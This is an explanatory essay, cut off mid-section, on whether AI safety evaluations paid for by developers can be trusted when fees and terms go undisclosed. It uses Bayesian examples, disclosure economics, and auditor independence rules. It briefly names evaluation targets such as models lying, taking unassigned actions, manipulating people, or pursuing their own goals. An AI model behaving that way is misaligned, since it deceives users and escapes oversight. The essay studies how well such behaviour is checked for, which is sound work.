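# Can AI evaluations paid for by the developer be trusted when the amount and the terms are not disclosed?

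## What a developer-funded evaluation is, and how common it is

An AI evaluation is a structured assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure capability, such as how much a model could help someone break into a company's network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned, and some examine the developer's safety procedures rather than the model.

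The companies that build these systems, called developers or labs, act on the results. They may make a model that is good at hacking refuse certain requests, or postpone the release of one that misbehaves in testing. The public learns about much of this from the system card, a document the developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and risks. Because a company has reasons to present its own product well, there has long been demand for outside evaluators, people or organisations separate from the developer that build or run the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists third-party evaluations among the key instruments for making the industry more transparent. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to work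 with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that October that nobody had settled who should fund outside evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. Developers already pay these evaluators in several ways.

### Who counts as an outsider

A developer that tests its own model is doing first-party evaluation. If it hires a contractor to do the testing, that is second-party evaluation. Third-party evaluation, strictly speaking, is done by an organization with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer.

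People in the field use "third-party" much more loosely than that, for almost anyone outside the company. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced what NPR describes as the first embedded third-party evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal systems much like an employee's. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, and NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either firm's press release. On the strict definition this is second-party evaluation, whatever the quality of the work.

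OpenAI has used the label "third-party" just as broadly. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad sorted the company's third-party work into three forms. OpenAI recruits outsiders for red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weak spots. It brings in specialists on particular risks, including government AI safety institutes. It also supports research on evaluation methods, such as Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a broad suite of tests. The label doesn't distinguish a government institute from a recruited red-teamer, although their relationships to OpenAI are very different.

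Under the strict definition, some of the best-known evaluators are neither contractors nor third parties. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, takes no payment from AI companies or their staff and decides its own research methods. But it also works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing, and it has disclosed that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Nobody can test a model before its release without some agreement with the company that holds it, so third-party evaluation in the strict sense will mostly concern models that are already on the market.

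Evaluators may also have ties to developers that would not appear on an invoice. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that anyone with enough expertise has probably had some contact with the companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that assessors may still hold shares in a former employer, or may later take a job at a company they assessed.

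### Building a test, assessing a model, funding a field

Developers pay outsiders for three quite different things, and the conflict of interest changes from one to the next.

A developer may pay to have a test built, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that people can run on many models. The best-known case is OpenAI's commission of 300 problems for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges. The group that builds a benchmark need not judge the payer's model, but the payer's interest can affect what the benchmark measures and who sees the questions and answers. A developer could fund tests in areas where its model already does well. If it holds the answers, it could also train on them, deliberately or through carelessness, and its scores would then no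 longer be comparable with a rival's. Releasing the test gives outsiders some protection, because anyone can read the questions, discard the bad ones and run the rest again.

Paying for an evaluation is more awkward when the model is the payer's own. The findings may delay a product or embarrass the company, which also decides whether to hire the evaluator again. The work is also hard to repeat, because nobody else has the model before release, and the public version may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

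The developer's reason for commissioning an assessment also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that some assessments have less to do with checking claims about a model's safety than with designing a custom test in a specialised field or adding capacity during periods of intensive testing. These are good reasons to hire an outside organisation, but readers who see one named in a system card will tend to assume it independently checked the developer's safety claims, when it may have only helped with testing.

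The third option is a grant programme. The developer calls for proposals and awards evaluation grants to the applicants it selects, giving them money, computing credits or model access to create or run their own evaluations. Researchers who hope for another grant have some reason to soften their criticism, but the larger problem is that the developer chooses which projects to fund. Suppose a company funds twenty teams to study biological weapons and none to study the working conditions of the people who moderate its training data. All twenty papers could be impeccable, but the literature would still lack research on a subject the company preferred not to examine, and no one could detect that gap by reading a single paper.

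These activities can overlap. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper on the site of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes four ways to develop evaluations, which are through governments, government contractors, AI companies themselves, and grants to third parties. It warns that developing an evaluation is sometimes hard to separate from conducting one. A team that builds a test has to try it on a model, and the easiest one to access may well be the funder's.

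### Money, credits and access

Cash is the simplest form of payment and probably the easiest to trace. Computing credits serve much the same purpose for a team whose main expense is running a model many thousands of times. Developers can also give evaluators access to things that money could not buy, such as a model months before its release, a version with its safeguards switched off, or internal records.

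Access to an unreleased model is a precondition for evaluating it, and counting that access as payment would make every pre-release evaluation a paid one, so the term would no longer be useful. Free use of commercial products is closer to a fee, because the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for it. METR's disclosure covers both kinds of access.

Whatever the support is called, the developer can withdraw it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) graded ten African evaluation projects on a four-step scale, from "none" (no documented control over targets, execution or publication) to "high" (full control over all three, limited only by resources). A project that controls its design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw gets only "partial", whether or not money changes hands. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026)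 illustrates the same worry with an invented evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing report will mean not being invited back.

In-kind support does not always give the developer control over the report, however. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published without needing their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Payment and control don't always go together, so an outsider needs to know about both.

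### Anthropic's 2024 call for evaluations

In July 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to apply for funding to develop new tests. Its announcement, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, is unusually detailed about what the company wanted.

Anthropic set three priorities. The first was tests tied to its AI Safety Levels, a scale in its Responsible Scaling Policy that sets how much security and safety work a model needs once it has certain capabilities. Topics included cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that operate autonomously, manipulation of people, and models that pursue goals of their own. The second was broader measures of capability and safety. Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions that would challenge even graduate students, tests in more languages, and tests of social effects such as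 bias, over-reliance and emotional attachment. The third was software that lets specialists write tests without coding, data for checking how well models grade other models, and support for large trials comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't.

Anthropic also gave applicants ten principles for a good evaluation and offered them direct contact with its experts, including people from its Frontier Red Team, Finetuning, and Trust & Safety teams. These experts would help refine each test over several rounds.

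Anthropic wrote that it offered "a range of funding options tailored to the needs and stage of each project". The announcement contains no total budget, typical grant size or number of grants. It also leaves out who would own the finished test, who would keep the answers, whether the grantee could publish results that reflected badly on Anthropic, and who would decide if the grantee and Anthropic's experts disagreed about a question.

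Some of that is normal. A call for proposals is an advertisement, and the conditions usually go into a contract with each recipient, so we can't tell from their absence here whether they were good or bad. Other funders do publish sums. The charity Founders Pledge, for example, reports a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force running manipulation evaluations for the EU's AI Office. The comparison is a little unfair, since Founders Pledge was describing grants it had already chosen and Anthropic was only inviting applications. Still, a funder can state the recipient, sum and purpose in two sentences.

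The Anthropic case is a useful example because it falls into more than one category. In form it is a grant programme, so the question is which topics the funder picked. The topics range widely and include some that could be uncomfortable for a chatbot company, such as dependence and attachment. None covers environmental impact or labour practices, though those are facts about a company more than about a model, and a grant for building tests would be an awkward way to study them.

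The product is a test, however, so it matters who sees it in advance. One of Anthropic's ten principles is that, where possible, an evaluation should not appear in the model's training data. In the same announcement, Anthropic offers grantees help from its Finetuning team, which adjusts its models after their initial training. This may be harmless, and people who train models know a lot about how tests go wrong, but an outsider would want to know what keeps the questions out of the training process. Anthropic does not explain this in the announcement.

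The main use of the top-priority tests is to measure Anthropic's own models against Anthropic's own thresholds, so the difficulty of the tests matters. Anthropic asked for evaluations hard enough to be relevant at its two higher levels, ASL-3 and ASL-4, and hard enough that a high score would convince experts that a major incident was possible. Its reason was sensible. In its experience, when models did well on a test, experts usually concluded that the test had been too easy for the result to be worrying. But a harder test gives lower scores, and on a test for dangerous capabilities a low score is good news for the developer. A company that sincerely wanted meaningful tests would ask for difficult ones, and so would a company that wanted to delay a finding that its models had crossed a threshold. The announcement is consistent with either motive, and telling them apart would require examining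 the tests as well as the grant agreements.

### Counting them

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the most direct attempt to measure how much of the published evidence comes from arrangements like these. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for the most advanced models, and traces each one to the organisation responsible for it and then to that organisation's funders. Developers had done 68% of the 519 evaluations internally.

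That leaves roughly 166 outside evaluations, a little over two per system card. The researchers describe outside evaluation as thin, with the same names recurring across developers, and they found that in some cases the evaluator's funders include the developers it helps to evaluate. The abstract doesn't say how many such cases there are, but there can be no more than about 166, so they are a minority of the evaluations in system cards. Most of the evaluations are companies testing their own models.

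They also report that the outside evaluators' money comes from a small group of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and that this funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were distributed among evaluators at random. This doesn't show that any funder influenced a finding, and in a field of a few dozen organisations, a handful of interested donors is about what one would expect.

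One limit of the method, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their network contains only what evaluators and funders disclose. It misses any payment that neither side mentions, so the count of developer-funded evaluators is a minimum. How close that minimum is to the true number depends on voluntary disclosure. For example, Epoch AI commits on its *support us* page to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. An evaluator without such a policy would appear to have fewer industry ties than Epoch AI does.

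Indirect ties are even harder to trace, because a table of direct funders would show only the charity through which the money passed. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He is a critic of the forum, calls his map incomplete, and used AI to help draw it, so individual links need checking. As he acknowledges, a link doesn't prove that anyone softened a report. His complaint is about the structure and how the public will see it, whatever the motives of the people in it.

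The figures also depend on how evaluations are counted and classified. The 519 evaluations across 75 cards average about seven per card, which seems low for documents that can exceed a hundred pages. Either many of the cards were short or the researchers counted in fairly large units. Classification is also hard when one organisation builds a benchmark and another runs it. If OpenAI reports its own model's score on FrontierMath, the result could reasonably be called an internal evaluation, an Epoch AI evaluation, or an OpenAI-funded one.

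The proportions are very different outside the system cards. The researchers' coalition EvalEval, which collects published test results, has 134,652 distinct scores on record and classes 92% of them as third-party and 8% as first-party. This is consistent with the 68%, because one outside group running dozens of public models through dozens of benchmarks will produce thousands of scores, while a developer's months of private testing may come to a few lines in a system card. However, 78% of the scores lack at least one detail of the set-up needed to repeat the test, which makes them harder to check.

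Other counts also show that a lot of outside work happens elsewhere. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developer release reports with 183 outside sources on social questions such as bias and privacy. The abstract of the later conference version, which the Munich research centre MCML reproduces, describes the developers' reporting as sparse and often superficial, and the outside work on bias and harmful content as broader and more rigorous.

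System cards are still the right place to look for undisclosed payment, because developers use them to present outside work as evidence about their own models. But the developer writes the card and decides which outside evaluations to cite. If it commissioned one, disliked the result and left it out, neither the 519 nor any other count based on system cards would include it.

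## What a reader can infer when the terms are unknown

A reader who finds a favourable outside evaluation in a system card usually knows little about the arrangement behind it, such as how much the developer paid, whether it had the right to block publication, or whether it hired other evaluators whose reports it kept private. The reader still has to decide how much to trust the evaluation.

A favourable report deserves trust to the extent that it should lower a reader's belief that the model has a serious flaw. This sense of "trust" is narrower than faith in the evaluator's honesty, but more useful because it can be expressed as a number. If a sensible reader's belief falls from 30% to 9%, the report deserves a lot of trust. If it falls only to 29%, the report deserves almost none, even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

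### One favourable report under four arrangements

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. All the figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of how real evaluators perform.

Suppose a reader thinks, before any testing, that there is a 30% chance the model has a serious flaw. An evaluator who tests a flawed model catches the flaw 80% of the time, and so wrongly gives a favourable report the other 20%. An evaluator who tests a sound model raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and so gives a favourable report 90% of the time. The developer hires one evaluator, who publishes the result whatever it is. If the report is favourable, the chance of a flaw is now

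(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 = 8.7%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 300 are flawed and 700 are sound. If 60 of the flawed models and 630 of the sound ones get favourable reports, then 60 of the 690 favourable reports are wrong.

The reader learns so much from a favourable report because sound models get one 90% of the time and flawed models 20% of the time. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so a neutral signal does not change any reader's belief. Hidden terms do harm by making a favourable report closer to neutral, which they can do in two ways.

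Undisclosed terms can hide selective publication. Suppose a developer secretly commissions three evaluators, who work independently, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. If each evaluator has an 80% chance of catching a flaw, all three catch it 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the developer of a flawed model has a favourable report to publish 48.8% of the time. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw in a sound model, the developer of a sound model has a favourable report to publish 99.9% of the time.

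The other is pressure. A single evaluator hopes the developer will hire them again, and so gives the model the benefit of the doubt. Suppose this cuts the chance of catching a real flaw from 80% to 40% (again an invented figure, not one taken from research on sponsorship in other fields). A flawed model then gets a favourable report 60% of the time, and a sound model still gets one 90% of the time.

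If the developer secretly hires three evaluators and all three also feel the pressure, they all catch the flaw only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time, so a flawed model gets at least one publishable report 93.6% of the time. The table shows the result for each arrangement, per 1,000 models.

| Arrangement | Flawed models (of 300) with a favourable report | Sound models (of 700) with a favourable report | Chance of a flaw, given the report |
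|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, free to publish | 60 | 630 | 60 ÷ 690 = 8.7% |
| Three evaluators, developer publishes one report | 146 | 699 | 146 ÷ 845 = 17.3% |
| One evaluator under pressure | 180 | 630 | 180 ÷ 810 = 22.2% |
| Three evaluators under pressure, developer publishes one report | 281 | 699 | 281 ÷ 980 = 28.7% |

With both selection and pressure, a reader who started at 30% ends at 28.7% and has learned almost nothing, even though the published document could be identical to the one that justified 8.7%.

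In this example, pressure on a single evaluator does more harm than choosing among three honest ones, but other numbers could reverse that. If the developer picked the best of ten honest reports, the reader's probability of a flaw would be 27.7%. The selection figures also assume that the evaluators make mistakes independently. If all three always reached the same verdict, perhaps because none had access to the part of the system where the flaw was, hiring three would gain the developer nothing and the probability would return to 8.7%.

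A developer can withhold an unfavourable report without acting in bad faith. Evaluators do raise false alarms, and a developer that believes its model is sound will be inclined to see the one unfavourable report among three as a mistake. If it leaves that report out, the reader is just as badly informed as if it had meant to deceive.

Most readers don't know which arrangement they are dealing with. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the developer hired one evaluator who was free to publish, or that it hired three under pressure and published the best report. Out of 1,000 models under each arrangement, 690 get a favourable report under the first and 980 under the second. Of these 1,670 reports, 60 + 281 = 341 are wrong, so a model with a favourable report has a 20.4% chance of a flaw, about two-thirds of the chance before the report. This is higher than 18.7%, the simple average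 of the chances under the two arrangements (8.7% and 28.7%), because a favourable report is more likely under the second arrangement and so raises its probability from 50% to 59%.

### What a publication veto changes

A publication veto is the developer's right to stop an evaluator from publishing a finding. It sounds like the most damaging term a contract could contain, but with a single evaluation a veto on its own doesn't weaken a favourable report at all. The developer would never have blocked that report, so it appears in exactly the same circumstances with the veto as without it, and the reader still ends at 8.7%. (An evaluator might soften a finding to get it past the developer, but then the harm comes from pressure, which lowers the chance of catching the flaw.)

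A developer's veto over publication changes what a reader can infer from a missing report. If evaluators are free to publish and no report appears, the reader can conclude that there was no evaluation and keep their estimate of the chance of a flaw at 30%. But if the developer has a veto and the reader knows that an evaluation took place, a missing report means the result was unfavourable. Of 1,000 models, 240 flawed ones and 70 sound ones get unfavourable reports, so the chance of a flaw is 240 ÷ 310, or 77.4%.

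Readers rarely know whether a developer commissioned an evaluation. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models are flawed, and that developers commission evaluations for half of the models, flawed and sound alike, then block the reports with bad results. The models without a published report are the 500 that nobody evaluated, 150 of them flawed, and the 155 whose reports were blocked, 120 of them flawed. A reader who knows only that half of the models were evaluated would put the chance that a model without a published report is flawed at 41.2% (270 of 655). For a model with a blocked report, the bad result would have justified 77%. If developers announced each evaluation when they hired the evaluator, readers could tell the two groups apart.

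Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada (2009), in *The ownership of ratings*, reach a similar conclusion about rating agencies in a more general model. They find that clients can get away with hiding their ratings only if they were unsure of their own quality when they hired the agency and outsiders could not observe the hiring. For some distributions of quality, hiding ratings also requires competition among raters, so having more evaluators would not necessarily help readers. An earlier version of the paper gives a real example of a publication veto, in which Standard & Poor's rated companies' corporate governance and let them decide whether to reveal the rating after seeing it.

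Both conditions fit AI developers reasonably well. A developer often commissions outside testing because it doesn't know what its model can do, and outsiders usually hear of the work only if the developer or the evaluator chooses to mention it.

A developer that can veto several evaluations can choose which reports are published. If all three honest evaluators published, three favourable reports would lower the chance of a flaw to 0.5%, while one favourable and two unfavourable reports would raise it to 85.9%. A reader who sees one favourable report and doesn't know the others exist can't tell which of these cases is true.

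A reader could infer much more from the published evaluation results if they knew how many results there were in all. Milgrom analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and a buyer who has time for only a few of them. The salesman shows the best ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because the buyer knows how many there are and assumes the missing ones are no better than the worst one shown. Someone reading a system card is roughly in a harder case, which Milgrom mentions but doesn't explore, where the buyer can't verify how many pieces of data the salesman has.

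Some researchers now treat selective reporting as normal in the field. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a market of developers, evaluators and customers in which a developer's published score on a benchmark is always the highest it has obtained so far. They chose this rule to represent how developers report in public, but they don't test it, so it isn't evidence of how often real developers withhold a bad result.

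### The argument that silence means the worst

There is a well-known argument in economics that a reader who doesn't know the terms should assume the worst arrangement, which here would mean staying at 28.7% rather than settling for something like 20.4%.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows the number. He may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" to get a better price. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers always assume the smallest number consistent with what he says, so he does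 best to tell them the exact number.

Economists call this unravelling. In the summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest* (2018), the firm with the best news discloses first. The audience then knows that a silent firm doesn't have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on until every firm has disclosed. Milgrom reaches the same result in his example of a salesman, and describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

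The argument also applies to evaluation contracts. A developer that hired one evaluator without conditions would gain by publishing the terms, since readers could then lower their estimate to 8.7%. Developers with slightly worse terms would follow, to avoid being confused with the rest, and in the end only those with the worst terms would stay silent. If a developer reveals that it commissioned only one evaluation, but not whether the evaluator's future work depended on the result, a sceptical reader would allow for pressure on the evaluator and lower the estimate only to 22.2%.

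In their research survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) point out that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets and that the argument needs several strong assumptions. Some of these assumptions fit AI evaluations better than others do.

**Sellers tell the truth and buyers can check.** Grossman contrasts a doctor who reports how many malpractice suits he faces, which anyone can verify, with one who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our evaluator was fully independent" is as hard to verify as the ulcer doctor's claim, but "The contract gives us no right to block publication" could be checked against the contract. The premise therefore holds well for the terms of a particular evaluation. It holds much less well for the number of evaluations, because Milgrom notes that his result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement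 "I have reported everything I know," and no contract can prove that there were no others.

**Buyers know that there is something to disclose.** Everyone knows the apple seller has counted his apples. If some sellers have no information, a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this point to explain why managers withhold information that would move the share price. The imaginary developers above did the same thing, since their blocked reports looked like evaluations that never happened.

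Silence about the terms is more serious in some kinds of evaluation than in others. A pre-release evaluation always involves terms of some kind, so a reader can reasonably hold silence about them against the developer. But researchers who test a public model for a university paper may have had a grant from the developer or may equally have had no contact with it, so always assuming an undisclosed contract would be unfair to a lot of independent work.

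Inferring bad terms from silence assumes that the silent party is free to speak. An evaluator may have signed a confidentiality clause that covers the fee, the terms or even the existence of the contract. Readers then can't infer anything about its integrity from its silence, because an evaluator with excellent terms would be just as silent as one with terrible terms. The developer's silence is more informative, because the developer could usually agree to lift the restriction. But the clause may bind both sides, and a reader who can't see it can't tell whether the evaluator asked for it, for instance to keep its fees from other clients.

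Inferring the worst from silence assumes that disclosure costs nothing. Grossman says his result fails when disclosure is costly. Later work that Dranove and Jin summarise shows that only sellers above some level of quality then find it worth the expense. They mention hospitals, where the highly ranked ones often advertise their rankings and the average ones keep quiet. Sellers of decent, middling quality then stay silent along with the worst, so assuming the worst of every silent seller is too harsh.

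Disclosing the terms could require legal review, the evaluator's consent and the release of details about internal systems that attackers might use. These are real obstacles to publishing a full contract, but hardly to publishing a single sentence saying whether the evaluator could publish without approval, so silence on that point should count for more. Dranove and Jin note that a seller with good results today may also withhold them for fear of having to disclose again when the results are worse. Similarly, a developer that published excellent terms for one model would face awkward questions if it left them out for the next.

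**Buyers agree on what is good.** All of Grossman's buyers prefer more apples. Readers would mostly agree that a publication veto is bad, but they would disagree about what a payment means. One reader might see $2 million as a sign that the developer had bought the evaluator, and another might see it as a sign that the testing was thorough. A payment of $20,000 could look reassuringly small or suspiciously cheap. According to the CLS Blue Sky post, silence is safest when the discloser is uncertain what its audience wants. A developer with nothing to hide could therefore have good reason to withhold the amount, so an undisclosed amount is weaker evidence of bad terms than an undisclosed veto.

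*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions. On average, the informed players accurately predicted how the others would interpret silence, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions.

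This result should worry people who rely on system cards, since most readers seldom find out whether a particular model had a flaw that the evaluator missed. If most readers are too trusting, though, a developer with middling terms loses nothing by staying silent and has little reason to disclose them. A careful reader should therefore treat silence as a bad sign, because the players in the experiment did hide bad news, but shouldn't assume the worst.

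### When nobody discloses

A developer may leave the terms out because system cards don't normally include them. If that is the custom, a reader can infer little from the omission about whether a developer is good or bad.

A reader can infer more from missing terms in an industry where disclosure is customary. In the earlier example, the reader thinks the best and worst arrangements equally likely. Suppose that developers with the worst terms never disclose them. If nine in ten developers with the best terms also don't disclose them, out of habit, a favourable report with no terms attached leaves the chance of a flaw at 20.9%, barely above the 20.4% the reader would reach by ignoring the silence. If disclosure were the custom and only two in ten developers with the best terms kept quiet, the same report would leave the chance at 26.2%.

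Even if no developer discloses its terms, developers may still have something to hide. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others, because disclosure could reduce demand across the industry. A developer with good terms might likewise stay silent to avoid revealing that evaluation contracts can contain vetoes, especially if its own older contracts did.

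Asking a developer about the terms of an evaluation can help readers tell whether its silence is only habit. Grossman observes that buyers who need only a few specific pieces of information can simply ask for them. His argument is weakest where buyers don't know what to ask, as with the countless possible defects in a house. With evaluations, readers do know what to ask. A journalist, customer or regulator can ask a developer how many evaluators it hired for a model and whether it could have stopped any of them from publishing. A developer that has never mentioned these things may just be following custom, but habit doesn't explain a refusal to answer, which is much stronger grounds for suspicion.

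## Why the amount matters: financial dependence

A reader who learns that an evaluator received $1 million knows very little about how far the evaluator would go to keep the developer happy. A developer that agreed to answer questions about an evaluation might still start with the fee, because it is a single number.

Two hypothetical evaluators each receive $1 million a year from the same developer. One has an annual budget of $2 million and the other has $20 million. If the developer stopped paying, the small evaluator would lose half its income and might have to dismiss half its staff. The large one would lose 5% and could probably manage by leaving a few jobs unfilled.

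Financial dependence is the share of an evaluator's present and expected income that comes from the developer it evaluates. Counting only this year's income, it is 50% for the small evaluator and 5% for the large one, though a system card would show the same fee for both. A reader therefore needs to know the evaluator's total income as well as the fee. American nonprofits report their total income to the tax authorities every year, so for many evaluators only the fee is missing.

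### Money still to come

An evaluator has little reason to please a developer for money it has already received and can keep. It can still lose future payments, however, and counting these can reverse the comparison between the two evaluators. Suppose the small evaluator's $1 million is a one-off grant, and the developer has made clear that no more will follow. The small evaluator's income next year will then be the same whatever it reports. The large evaluator's $1 million, by contrast, is the first year of a contract that it expects to grow to $5 million a year. Over the following four years, it expects $20 million from the developer and $76 million from other sources, so the developer accounts for 20.8% of its expected income. An outsider who saw only this year's accounts would wrongly conclude that the small evaluator had more reason to please the developer.

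Possible renewal puts financial pressure on an evaluator only if the chance of renewal depends on the findings. Suppose a renewal is worth $1 million, and the evaluator thinks it has an 80% chance of getting it after a favourable report and a 50% chance after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report then costs the evaluator $300,000 on average, which is 15% of a $2 million budget but 1.5% of a $20 million one. If the developer had signed for several years in advance, with no right to cancel, an unfavourable report would cost the evaluator nothing over those years.

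In the earlier example, pressure cut the evaluator's chance of catching a real flaw to 40%, which left a 22.2% chance of a flaw despite a favourable report. An evaluator with less to lose might still have a 70% chance of catching it, which would lower the chance of a flaw despite a favourable report to 12.5%. No established method converts the developer's share of an evaluator's income into a detection rate, so financial dependence is only a rough guide to how much a reader should discount a report.

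In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI writes that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, either as direct payment or by covering the cost of using its models, and that some of them decline. It adds that "No payment is ever contingent on the results". This rules out a bonus for favorable results, but OpenAI could still pay a critical evaluator its full fee and never hire it again without breaking that promise. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?"

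### Where auditors draw the line

Accountants have faced this problem for much longer, because companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes an ethics code, adopted or adapted by many countries, that limits how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client. The limits are strictest for listed companies and others whose accounts matter to the public. If such a client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant, before it issues its second opinion, would address the threat to its independence. The public must also be able to find out about the dependence. If it continues for five years, the firm must step down as auditor unless there is a compelling public-interest reason for it to stay. For other clients, the threshold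 is 30% for five years, and exceeding it calls for an outside review but not resignation.

By this standard the large evaluator, at 5%, would not have to act, while the small one, at 50%, could keep a client covered by the stricter rules for only five years. The 15% threshold is a convention, and an auditor at 14% is not necessarily safe. The percentage also counts only fees the firm receives now or is likely to receive for the year, so it would not reflect the large evaluator's hopes of a bigger contract.

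The limit would be very hard for an AI evaluator to meet on developers' fees alone, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, while auditors can draw on thousands of clients. If an evaluator's only income were equal fees from the six companies whose executives signed the White House document in September 2026, each would provide 16.7% of it, which is over the limit. The evaluator would need at least seven equal clients. An evaluator that wants to be as independent as an auditor must therefore find donors, governments or customers in other industries.

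These rules don't bind AI evaluators, and not all evaluators claim to be auditors. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and described its early work on them as informal pilots. The limit is still a useful yardstick, because readers of system cards rely on outside evaluators much as investors rely on auditors.

### Epoch AI's donors and clients

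Epoch AI, the nonprofit that built FrontierMath, publishes more about its income than most, but its disclosure is partial. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the date and sum for nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. It also names the organisations that Epoch AI has worked with under contract, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but gives no sums for these contracts. OpenAI appears three times, for developing FrontierMath in 2024/25 and for two further FrontierMath projects in 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI commissioned model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic commissioned a "small pilot" for a new benchmark in 2024.

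Epoch AI doesn't disclose what AI developers pay it, but it doesn't give sums for its other clients either, including the British government, the EU's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. It normally publishes what donors give and leaves out what clients pay, so a reader can't conclude that it is hiding the developers' fees in particular.

The donations can also be used to work out how large a fee would have to be to matter. The table shows what share of Epoch AI's income a single developer's fee would make up each year, assuming the donations listed for that year were its only other income.

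| Year | Donations with a listed sum | Share of income from a $1 million fee | Fee that would reach 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.2 million | 19.2% | $0.74 million |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | 9.1% | $1.76 million |
| 2026, to October | $26.7 million | 3.6% | $4.7 million |

The same $1 million would have put Epoch AI over the auditors' limit in 2024 and well under it in 2026. These figures are rough because a grant dated 2025 may have to last several years, which would make the true shares higher, while income from other clients would make them lower. Epoch AI writes that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so its clients together provide less than half, but a single client could still provide more than 15%.

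Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit mainly on its public research. That is a sensible way for a charity to treat very rich companies, but it means that losing a client would leave Epoch AI with less money for its own research, whereas an evaluator that charged only its costs would lose only the project.

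The largest dependence in these accounts is Epoch AI's on one donor, Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. It gave roughly 96% of the about $50 million in donations that Epoch AI has listed since 2022. Coefficient Giving doesn't build AI models, so this isn't financial dependence on a developer, but the foundation's opinion of Epoch AI matters more to Epoch AI's funding than the opinions of all its other donors combined.

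### METR's cash, computing and access

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, so it doesn't depend on them for cash. METR's *Why donate?* also applies this rule to donations made at an employee's direction, but doesn't mention former employees or the companies' shareholders.

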